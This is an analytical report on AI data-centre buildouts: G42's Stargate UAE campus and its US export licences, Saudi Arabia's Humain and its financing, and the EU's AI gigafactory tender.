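Nobody has published the number of chips installed in the two buildings. The evidence consists of one delivery, one index entry and one projection:

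- **The delivery.** In May 2026 the ambassador announced that a first batch had arrived and more were on the way, but The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) gives no quantity. The South China Morning Post identified the chips as Blackwell Ultra, the family that includes the GB300.
- **The index entry.** The State of AI Report's index lists 35,000 GB300s as installing. This is exactly the number that the US government authorised for G42 in November 2025, so it may reflect the paperwork rather than a count of deliveries.
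- **The projection.** Epoch AI's page, updated on 18 November 2026, shows no computing in operation and projects 253,000 H100e once the 200 megawatts are running. Its latest satellite image of the site is a year older than the update, so the zero is an inference from the building schedule.

The 35,000 chips would equal about 89,000 H100e. At 2,216 watts each, they would need 78 megawatts of IT power, or 39% of the first phase. The full 200 megawatts could power about 90,000 GB300s, or 228,000 H100e. Epoch AI projects slightly more, the equivalent of 100,000 chips, which is also G42's reported share of the annual quota. Epoch AI treats the 200 megawatts as IT power. If the figure includes cooling, the buildings would hold only 53,000 to 82,000 chips.

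On this evidence, little or nothing had been deployed by early December. Epoch AI had expected both buildings to be operational on 1 December, but a week later Khazna reported the start of commissioning.

Epoch AI's median estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt also looks optimistic. It projects 2.02 million H100e by then, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. That is about 2,200 H100e per megawatt for the last 800 megawatts, nearly twice the GB300's figure, so the projection depends on later-generation chips. It also depends on eight more 100-megawatt buildings. The first two took about 18 months from land clearing to completion. If work on the other eight starts around the new year and takes as long, they will be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. G42's own estimate, in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), was three years from October 2025.

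### Why G42 needs Washington's permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides where advanced American chips may go. It sorts countries into groups, and a country can belong to more than one. Group A is for trusted partners, and Group D is for countries that raise a particular concern. Within Group D, D:4 covers missile technology and D:5, which includes China, covers countries under a US arms embargo. Since May 2025, BIS has enforced its licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips on shipments to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and on companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026.

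G42's links to Chinese companies also worried officials in the Biden administration, who held up its chips (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The investment came with an assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, that set binding rules on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The agreement was supposed to clear the way for Nvidia's chips, but both companies later complained that approvals were still slow.

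The May 2025 agreement between the two governments changed the policy but granted no licences. Patel and colleagues wrote that week that, based on their industry model, G42 alone was ordering hundreds of thousands of chips for 2026. Permission came six months later, for far fewer chips. On 19 November 2025, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the US Department of Commerce had authorised exports to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits each company to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about a third of the 100,000 chips G42 could reportedly keep each year.

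Al Mubarak instead compared the 35,000 chips with the UAE's stock at the time, which he put at a "couple of thousand", and said the increase was like accelerating from 5 km an hour to 250. He was presumably counting only advanced chips in Emirati hands, since CNAS lists more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud alone. Either way, the country had far fewer chips of its own than it planned to acquire.

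### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5, among the closest partners. By itself, this would have ended the enforcement of the chip licence requirement for nearly everyone in the country. BIS chose to keep the requirement and exempt a list of approved recipients. The text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) treats recipients as follows:

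- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, need no licence. State-owned companies and government contractors do not share this exemption.
- **Two Emirati AI companies** need no licence for now. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42 and Core42.
- **Listed American companies and their subsidiaries** need no licence. Freifeld's examples are Amazon, Apple and xAI.
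- **MGX**, an Emirati company, still needs licences, but BIS intends to review applications involving it favourably.
- **Everyone else** in the UAE still needs a licence.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot import chips under it and pass them to a company that BIS has not approved. Separate rules on prohibited uses and users still apply.

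The ceiling of 35,000 no longer limits what G42 can buy for approved users. The rest of the first phase can be filled without another application, if Nvidia has the chips to sell. The Emirati government could in principle buy chips for its own research on the same terms, which makes it one of the few governments with a standing US exemption that names them.

The two Emirati companies will have to apply to BIS to keep their exemption unless they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, registering a new parent company in the United States or selling a majority to American investors. If G42 became American, it could still have Emirati state money behind it, but the chips at the centre of the UAE's national programme would belong to a US company.

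BIS could also withdraw the whole arrangement. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that the UAE's new status is purely administrative, so the US can revise it quickly at any time. The law firm thinks the policy announcement and the legal text differ most on AI chips. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, BIS kept the licence requirement for the most powerful chips through comments in the rule's preamble, and amended the regulation itself only for less powerful ones.

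The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain did not benefit from it. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had already described the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent.

### What G42 has to do in return

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish them in its statement. Patel and colleagues describe the risks such conditions have to cover. Someone could move the chips to China, a Chinese company could rent them where they are, or a thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights fit into a few terabytes, however much the training cost.

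Patel and colleagues consider the risk of chips being diverted overblown, because American companies or their close partners will run most of the machines. Nvidia has suggested software that reports each chip's location, but a person with physical access could fake the report. Inspectors can count the servers in person, but this would not detect misuse by remote customers, which leaves every server in place.

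G42's answer to remote misuse is a system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy, it uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and gives US partners a live view of who is using American chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that it could give American policymakers "total transparency", though he also called it voluntary. It is still unclear how well the system works, because the embassy describes it as a pilot and both the embassy and Helberg represent governments that want the partnership to succeed.

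The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) adds a general restriction on exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, other D:5 countries or Macau. Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also imposed new licence requirements on five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore but not the UAE.

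These conditions limit who can be a tenant. If G42 has empty halls, it cannot easily fill them with Chinese AI developers, who have money and are short of advanced chips. The campus therefore depends more on American customers than one might expect from its 5 GW capacity.

### Iranian strikes and a possible redesign

The US and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. In March, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and two Amazon data centres in the UAE were damaged. Their services were still disrupted in September, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target. The video included a map of the site, which is next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where the US stations aircraft.

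Work on the campus continued. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, cites people familiar with the matter who said state-backed companies kept building after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war. Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington in May that the UAE would "harden what needs hardening".

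On 11 September, Reuters reported that the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller sites across the country. Stan's summary lists the protections under discussion: underground halls, rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive military work, blast-resistant concrete, and air defences that can shoot down or jam drones. Reuters relied on six unnamed people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. It could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect cost and schedule.

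According to Khazna's December announcement, the first 200 megawatts are at the original campus and builders are mobilising for the next phase. The published summary does not specify whether that phase will follow the old layout. OpenAI's first chips in the country will go into the two finished buildings, at the site shown on the Iranian map, whatever the government decides about the rest of the campus.

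A dispersed campus would be less useful for frontier research, because large models are easiest to train on chips in one place. Small sites are well suited to inference, because each can answer users' questions on its own. Inference was already part of the plan in the 2025 announcement, which promised fast service to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km. Dispersal would also cost more per megawatt because of the digging and duplicate equipment, though nobody has published an estimate.

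### G42's data centres elsewhere

Stargate is the largest of several G42 projects. Khazna is mainly a colocation company, providing buildings, power and cooling for customers' own servers. Core42 rents out chips, some of them in other companies' buildings abroad.

| Site | Capacity | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Ajman, UAE | 100 MW | Nearing delivery, December 2026 |
| Mafraq and Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | 60 MW together | Due in December and August 2026 |
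| Expansion for Microsoft, UAE | 200 MW | Committed |
| Cairo, Egypt | 25 MW at first | In development, 2025 |
| Fort Worth, Texas | 10 MW | Core42 running it, May 2025 |
| Upstate New York | 70 MW | Core42 running it, May 2025 |

The Ajman site is the closest to Stargate in purpose. S&P Global (2025) describes 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, designed for AI. Epoch AI found that the project had slipped by more than a year, and used it to judge how fast Khazna would finish the Stargate buildings. If GB300s filled all 100 megawatts, Ajman would hold about 114,000 H100e, but Khazna's customers there may install other hardware. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* gives the figure of 60 megawatts for Abu Dhabi, which could just as well power ordinary business servers.

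Microsoft's 200 megawatts are part of a $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE, according to Chambers. The chips there will presumably belong to Microsoft, with Khazna as the landlord. They could form a second American computing centre in the UAE as big as the first phase of Stargate, but they would add nothing to the Emirati state's own stock of chips.

The American sites in the table come from Patel and colleagues, who wrote that the New York campus could pass 200 megawatts in 2026. Seventy megawatts could power between 28,000 and 85,000 H100e, depending on the chips and the cooling. Even the lower figure is well above the "couple of thousand" chips that Al Mubarak said were in the UAE in December 2025. If both accounts are right, most of G42's AI computing at that point was in the United States, where it needed no export licence and was out of reach of Iranian missiles. CNAS's index would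 leave those sites out because they are abroad.

G42 also uses hardware from Cerebras, an American chip company. The UAE Embassy lists Cerebras among the country's partners but does not say how large any of the systems are, so the totals here exclude them.

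## Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain is a Saudi state company that builds data centres, rents out AI computing and develops its own Arabic models. Since its launch in May 2025, it has promised up to 600,000 Nvidia chips and more than 6 GW of capacity. By early December 2026, the best evidence that any of this was running was an announcement about an unspecified number of AMD chips.

### Owners and money

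The Public Investment Fund (PIF), a Saudi sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion, set up Humain. According to FARA's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), the launch statement filed with the US government, Humain was to operate and invest across the whole AI industry. Wamda (2025) reported that Humain absorbed another state AI firm, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, the same year.

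On 1 November 2026 the oil company Aramco acquired 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) gives the price as about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus "AI, compute, and digital assets" of unstated size. The Saudi state controls both Aramco and PIF, so the deal brought in cash but no outside owner.

Humain is looking for outside money too. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029 and has begun assembling a team to prepare. Hancock quotes an adviser who links the plan to PIF's demand that its companies rely less on state money. According to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), Humain had announced neither a firm date nor the size of the offering as of September.

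Humain hopes to raise $2.5 billion for a data centre fund, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات*. The fund would help pay for 250 megawatts of capacity that Humain is building with a Saudi contractor, Al Moammar Information Systems, and the project could grow to 1 gigawatt. A separate partnership with AirTrunk, a data centre developer owned by Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, starts with about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

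These sums would pay for only a small part of Humain's plans. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion for 1 GW. At that rate, the 3 GW that Humain wants by 2030 would cost about $114 billion, and Aramco's cash would pay for less than 70 MW. Aramco's cash, the hoped-for fund, AirTrunk's initial investment and $667 million of loans signed in November total about $8.8 billion, enough for about 230 MW. That total excludes PIF's own money, and some tenants will bring their own chips, which would reduce Humain's costs.

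### What Humain has promised and what is running

| Promise | Size | Due | Latest known state, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in total | Up to 600,000 | Late 2028 | First delivery in December 2025 |
| First phase of the Nvidia chips | 18,000 GB300s | No firm date | Completion not confirmed |
| Expanded Nvidia plan of October 2026 | About 27,000 chips, 84 MW | From late 2026 | First 6,000 or so due to start going in |
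| AMD chips | 500 MW at first, now up to 1 GW | 2030 | Some running, number not published |
| Qualcomm inference chips | 200 MW | 2026 | No confirmation that any are running |
| Data centre for xAI | Over 500 MW | No date | Framework agreement |
| Amazon "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 chips | No date | Announced |
| All Humain data centres | Over 6 GW | 2034 | Mostly planned |

Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) gives the total of 600,000 and the xAI and Amazon figures. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* gives the Qualcomm figure. It also assigns the 6 GW to the AMD venture alone, probably by mistake. Hancock gives 6 GW as Humain's target for the whole kingdom, and the AMD venture aims for 1 GW.

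Adding up the rows would count many chips twice, because the xAI and Amazon sites would probably use Nvidia chips already counted in the 600,000. Some of the 600,000 may never reach Saudi Arabia, because the Nvidia partnership also covers data centres in the United States, where Humain is working with a company called Global AI.

If all 600,000 chips were GB300s, they would equal about 1.5 million H100 equivalents and need 1.33 GW of IT power, or 1.86 GW in total at a PUE of 1.4. In September 2026 Humain was targeting 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030. It has therefore promised to deploy enough chips by late 2028 to fill nearly all the data centres it expected to have in 2030. Unless a large share of the chips goes to the United States, either they will arrive late or there will be far fewer than 600,000.

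The Amazon figure is hard to convert to H100e. Saudi Gazette describes up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs, which would be 380,000 H100e if they were GB300s. But Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) also announces a deal for Amazon's own AI chips. If the AI Zone used only Trainium2s, it would have about 100,000 H100e. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported in August that Amazon's Saudi cloud project was ready to launch in 2026, but that could mean its general cloud service rather than the AI Zone.

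Nvidia announced the first phase, a single machine with 18,000 GB300s, in May 2025. The machine would provide about 45,500 H100 equivalents and need 40 megawatts of IT power. On 29 December 2025, Amin announced a first delivery of Nvidia chips, without giving a number, and said the team would have "everything up and running before the start of the new year", which was three days away. Epoch AI assumes a typical chip takes one or two quarters to install, so the delivery was probably small.

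**AMD chips.** At the end of August 2026, AMD, Humain and Cisco announced that AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia. Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* describes this as a production deployment. The companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

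In November 2025 the US licensed Humain to import advanced American chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. Unless Washington has since approved more, Humain cannot have imported more than that under the new policy, so the licence sets a rough upper limit on what it can have running. The evidence of deliveries suggests a much smaller number.

### The building sites

In August 2025 Amin said that Humain had begun building sites of up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam and planned to open them in early 2026. It is unclear how much of either site has opened. In October 2026 Humain was still looking for a contractor to build Al-Saad, a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract at about $1 billion, with an option to double the capacity.

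The 250-megawatt project with Al Moammar is further along. It began as a contract for 50 megawatts and is now worth more than 8.77 billion riyals, or $2.3 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an article on an investment blog, reports that another company, Edarat, has a $52.7 million contract to design and supervise the additional 200 megawatts. Most of the project may therefore still be at an early stage.

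Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building 100 megawatts of data centre capacity at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). This is part of a 360-megawatt phase of a campus that the companies want to expand to 1.5 gigawatts. MEED gives 2028 as the date for the first 100 megawatts, while Nexithon Technologies says capacity will arrive in stages from the last quarter of 2027.

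DataVolt's original agreement with Neom, signed in February 2025 before Humain existed, was for 1.5 GW to be operating by 2028. The capacity now due that year is 100 MW.

Humain also plans a single 6 GW campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has chosen an infrastructure contractor on an "early contractor involvement" basis. In such arrangements, a builder usually helps with the design before the parties agree on the full scope and price, so the award is only an early step towards building 6 GW.

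Oxagon's first 100 MW, the Al Moammar project and Al-Saad add up to 450 MW, less than a quarter of 1.9 GW. This total excludes AirTrunk's campus and a joint venture with center3, part of the Saudi telecoms group stc, which is supposed to begin with 250 MW and reach 1 GW.

### What the November 2026 loans pay for

In November 2026 Humain signed two loans worth up to 2.5 billion riyals, or $667 million, with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the loans are the first under Infra's programme for AI data centres.

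| | GPU loan | Power loan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $293 million | $373 million |
| Pays for | GPUs and their installation | Substations, transmission lines and grid connections |
| Capacity | About 25 MW of IT power | Up to 1 GW of future IT power |
| GB300s that would fit | About 11,300 | About 450,000 |
| H100e | About 28,500 | About 1.14 million |

The split comes from Nexithon Technologies, and the last two rows apply the GB300's figures to it. The GPU loan would help to buy about 25,000 H100e, a fortieth of the million that a headline about $667 million and 1 GW could easily suggest. Those 25,000 H100e are about 1% of the computing that OpenAI probably has for research in late 2026.

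Even those 28,500 H100e will need more money than the GPU loan provides. The loan works out at $11.7 million per megawatt, or about $26,000 per GB300. Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole Stargate UAE project at $37.9 million per megawatt, and a building like Al-Saad costs about $10 million per megawatt. That leaves roughly $28 million per megawatt for chips and other equipment, of which the loan would cover about two-fifths. Humain could pay the rest from Aramco's cash.

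Paying for the power first is sensible. Substations and transmission lines take a long time to build and remain useful for decades, whereas chips bought today would fall further behind newer models while they sat unused until the power was connected. The risk is that the state ends up with a 1 GW connection and too few tenants to use it.

The loans also replace part of a framework that Humain and Infra announced in January 2026, for up to $1.2 billion and 250 megawatts. SpaceDaily's *Press Release from Business Wire* (2026) describes its terms as non-binding. Ten months later, they had signed contracts for 56% of the money, but for GPUs that would use only a tenth of the 250 megawatts. They have not disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much Humain has drawn.

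Infra's published lending rules require tenants for at least half of a project's capacity by the time the financing closes. Tenants in "advanced negotiation" count towards that half, so a project can meet the requirement before any tenant has signed a contract.

### Who would use the chips

The expanded Nvidia plan of October 2026 has the clearest division between users. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts are for a US customer that Humain has not named, and the other 34 are for all other users.

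The plan consists of 14 megawatts of B300s and 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips, so the customer's 50 megawatts must include at least 36 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips. Depending on the mix, the customer would get 15,000 to 16,800 of the 27,000 chips, leaving 10,200 to 12,000. EconoTimes reports that Humain wants the expansion to serve businesses, developers and "AI innovators", so Humain would have to divide the remainder between Saudi models and other paying customers.

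The other large projects lean towards foreign users as well:

- **Oxagon.** Nebius, a cloud company that rents computing to AI developers, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, half of the first 100. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls it an anchor customer, and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) calls it the campus's first.
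- **The xAI site.** It would train and run Grok, xAI's model. If GB300s filled the site, it would have about 570,000 H100e if the 500 megawatts are IT power, or about 410,000 if they are total power at a PUE of 1.4. The higher figure is close to everything SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.
- **The AI Zone.** Amazon would install and manage the chips, presumably for its own cloud customers. Humain could be one of them.
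- **The AMD chips.** They serve Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, in proportions that the companies have not published.

The main Saudi users would be Aramco, which plans to use Humain's computing in its industrial operations, and Humain itself. Humain develops the Arabic language model ALLaM and a chatbot built on it, Humain Chat, which it hopes will reach more than 400 million Arabic speakers. It has not published how many chips it sets aside for the model and the chatbot.

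Even a small share could be useful. If Humain kept all 10,200 remaining chips in the October plan for its own models, they would provide at least 26,000 H100e, even if they were only as fast as the GB300. On the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's costs, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-4o's in about a month. But Humain would earn no rent from the chips during that month, and it needs revenue to impress investors before a share sale.

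Humain could also use halls that have no outside tenant yet for its own work. Nexithon Technologies points out that investors would need to know what price Humain charges itself, because internal use at a generous price could make demand look stronger than it is.

### "On track", according to Humain

According to Hancock, Humain told Bloomberg in early September 2026 that it was on track to reach 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, despite the war with Iran. Two months later, the announcement of Aramco's purchase gave the 2030 target as 3 GW. Aramco's contribution of computing assets may explain some of the increase, or the two figures may measure different things. Neither target requires Humain to have much capacity running in 2026, so it can miss its early opening dates and still describe the 2030 goal as on track.

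All of Saudi Arabia's data centres together had a capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. To reach 3 GW, Humain alone would have to build more than six times that in under five years. Its lower target of 1.9 GW would only match the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if about half the announced capacity gets built. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital there, told Hancock that a listing could lower the cost of borrowing. He also saw a timing problem, because Humain would sell shares in 2029, before most of its construction spending.

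The shortage of firm customers is probably the more serious difficulty, since lenders and shareholders both want signed contracts. Nebius's preliminary agreement covers 5% of the gigawatt that the power loan is meant to connect. Foreign tenants also have to consider the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and American chips are harder to obtain in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE.

Humain is trying to create some of the demand itself. Amin plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates described this to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The fund may bring in tenants, but they would pay some of their rent with money Humain had invested in them.

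## The EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union wants private companies to build and own the planned data centres it calls "AI gigafactories", with the EU and its member states among the customers. In the Gulf, by contrast, state companies commission data centres and then look for tenants. By early December 2026 the EU had not chosen a builder for any gigafactory, so the programme had no chips running.

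### From five sites to seven

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactory plan at an AI summit in France in February 2025. Early versions had four or five sites. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes the April 2025 plan, which had five sites for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100e. A €20 billion fund was meant to cover about a third of the capital cost. The gigafactories would supplement 19 smaller "AI factories", which have up to 25,000 H100e each and serve start-ups, small companies and researchers.

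A site of 100,000 H100e was large for Europe but not for the industry. According to Sieker's list of clusters, xAI's Colossus reached that size in 2024.

An informal call for ideas drew 77 proposals, with possible sites in ten countries, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In December 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen put their combined value at more than €230 billion over three to five years, in remarks reposted in Awesome Capital's *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025). The proposals were expressions of interest and did not commit anyone to spending.

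The EU also needed a new law. The Commission proposed it in July 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), and the Council adopted it as Regulation 2026/150 the following January. It gives responsibility for the gigafactories to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body through which the EU and 38 participating countries buy shared supercomputers. Virkkunen had promised a formal call for early 2026, but EuroHPC JU did not open it until 30 July. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites, four of them smaller than the original 100,000 H100e.

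### Two sizes of site, two phases

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
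| EU and national money per site, both phases | Up to €1 billion | Up to €2 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The slides from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) give minimum sizes for successive phases, which press coverage has presented as ranges. For example, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) gives 25,000 to 75,000 chips for the smaller sites and 40,000 to 100,000 for the larger ones. A medium site that opens with 25,000 H100e therefore has to triple its capacity to become a full gigafactory. If all seven sites go ahead, they will have at least 220,000 H100e in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2.

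EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) base the full sizes on Europe's most powerful AI factory, the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has a capacity of about 24,000 H100e. A gigafactory must have three to four times that capacity. The document uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement and rewards bidders for installing the newest chips. A large gigafactory of 100,000 H100e could use about 40,000 GB300s, which would need roughly 88 megawatts of IT power, less than a tenth of a gigawatt. EuroHPC JU converts chip capacities using its own benchmark table, so its figures may differ somewhat from Epoch AI's.

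A consortium may spread its gigafactory over several sites or countries, but at least one site must reach full size by itself. This prevents bidders from counting a group of small data centres as a gigafactory.

### How the public purchase works

1. **Governments commit money.** Each participating state chooses whether to back medium or large sites, and agrees to at least match the EU's contribution to a site on its territory. If no site there wins, the state owes nothing.
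2. **Companies bid.** They can form a consortium or set up a new company. The bidders need an average turnover above €200 million and recent experience of building and running an AI data centre of at least 5 megawatts. An organisation based in the EU and under European control has to lead.
3. **EuroHPC JU ranks the bids.** Independent experts and a financial institution assess them. The ranking depends on quality, the amount of computing, the services on offer and the price per chip-hour for public users. Member states have no part in the evaluation.
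4. **The winners build phase 1.** They sign a framework contract and a first specific contract, then have up to 18 months to get the site ready. They have to finance the construction themselves.
5. **The public buyers pay for time.** Payments normally start once EuroHPC JU has accepted the finished installation. Each government decides who uses its share of the time.
6. **The site expands.** The winners have up to 12 months to reach full size, under further contracts and with further public money.

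The conditions for bidders come from the June slides, which EuroHPC JU labelled preliminary. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, lists 18 EU members that had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the launch, including the five most populous: Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The nine that had not signed were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia.

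The regulation would also have let governments pay for part of the equipment up front. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU expected bidders to choose between a grant for equipment and a purchase of computing time. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, notes that the final tender offers only the purchase.

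Under either method, the EU may contribute at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, which excludes the building and its general utilities. An equal national contribution brings the public share to about a third. According to EuroHPC JU's answers, payments for computing time would run for about five years and include an allowance for the cost of capital, so that they are worth as much as an up-front grant.

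The consortium would therefore own the chips, and the public buyers would pay to use the gigafactories. When the contract ended, the governments would own none of the hardware, though the first chips would be about five years old by then. The arrangement protects the governments if construction fails, because they pay little or nothing until the site works. A consortium that wants some of the money early has to provide a bank guarantee.

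### The €30 billion and the €1 billion

The Commission advertises the programme as a €30 billion investment:

| Source | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, phase 1 | €1 billion | Secured in the current EU budget |
| Member states, phase 1 | At least €1 billion | Some national budgets unfinished |
| EU, phase 2 | €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028 |
| Member states, phase 2 | At least €4 billion | Depends on the EU's share |
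| Private investors | More than €20 billion | Expected |

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the committed money at about €1 billion, roughly 3% of the headline figure. Adding the national contributions to phase 1 would raise that to about 7%. Rhein-Zeitung (2026), in *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*, reported that almost €10 billion of public funding was available, but four-fifths of that depends on a budget the EU has not adopted.

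The €20 billion figure has also changed meaning. Sieker describes it as the size of a fund that would pay a third of the costs under the 2025 plan, while EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives it as the amount private investors will contribute.

The 17% limit could reduce the public money further. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment. Open Future cites a Commission estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion for an entire gigafactory. At €5 billion, the EU could pay no more than €850 million, even if the whole budget went on computing equipment.

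Nobody has published how much computing time the public buyers will get, but the price of renting chips gives a rough idea. Long-term rentals cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in 2025, and perhaps $2 in 2026. The estimate below treats a euro as a dollar for simplicity:

1. In phase 1, the EU and the host country together pay up to €200 million for a medium site.
2. Five years have about 43,800 hours, so the budget is roughly €4,600 an hour.
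3. At $1.30 to $2, that pays for 2,300 to 3,500 H100e around the clock, or 9% to 14% of the site.
4. The same calculation for a large site gives 4,600 to 7,000 H100e, or 11% to 18%.

Across all seven sites, public buyers would get the use of 23,000 to 35,000 H100e in phase 1, about 1 to 1.5 times the computing that JUPITER already provides. They could get more if competition between bidders lowers prices, as EuroHPC JU expects. If governments also spend the phase 2 money and prices stay the same, the public buyers' share would grow to between 115,000 and 175,000 H100e.

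### Who planned to bid

| Bid | Who is behind it | Probable size | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | SETT (a state technology company), Telefónica, ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing, the Catalan government | Large | Well behind schedule, September 2026 |
| Portugal | Banco Português de Fomento, the state development bank | Large | Preparing a bid for the port of Sines, September 2026 |
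| Germany | Deutsche Telekom and partners | Large | No investment decision, November 2026 |
| Germany | Schwarz Digits | Large | Contender, July 2026 |
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda, Skeleton | Medium | Planning to bid, November 2026 |

The probable sizes are based on Haeck's report that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing the largest hubs, so five countries were competing for three large sites.

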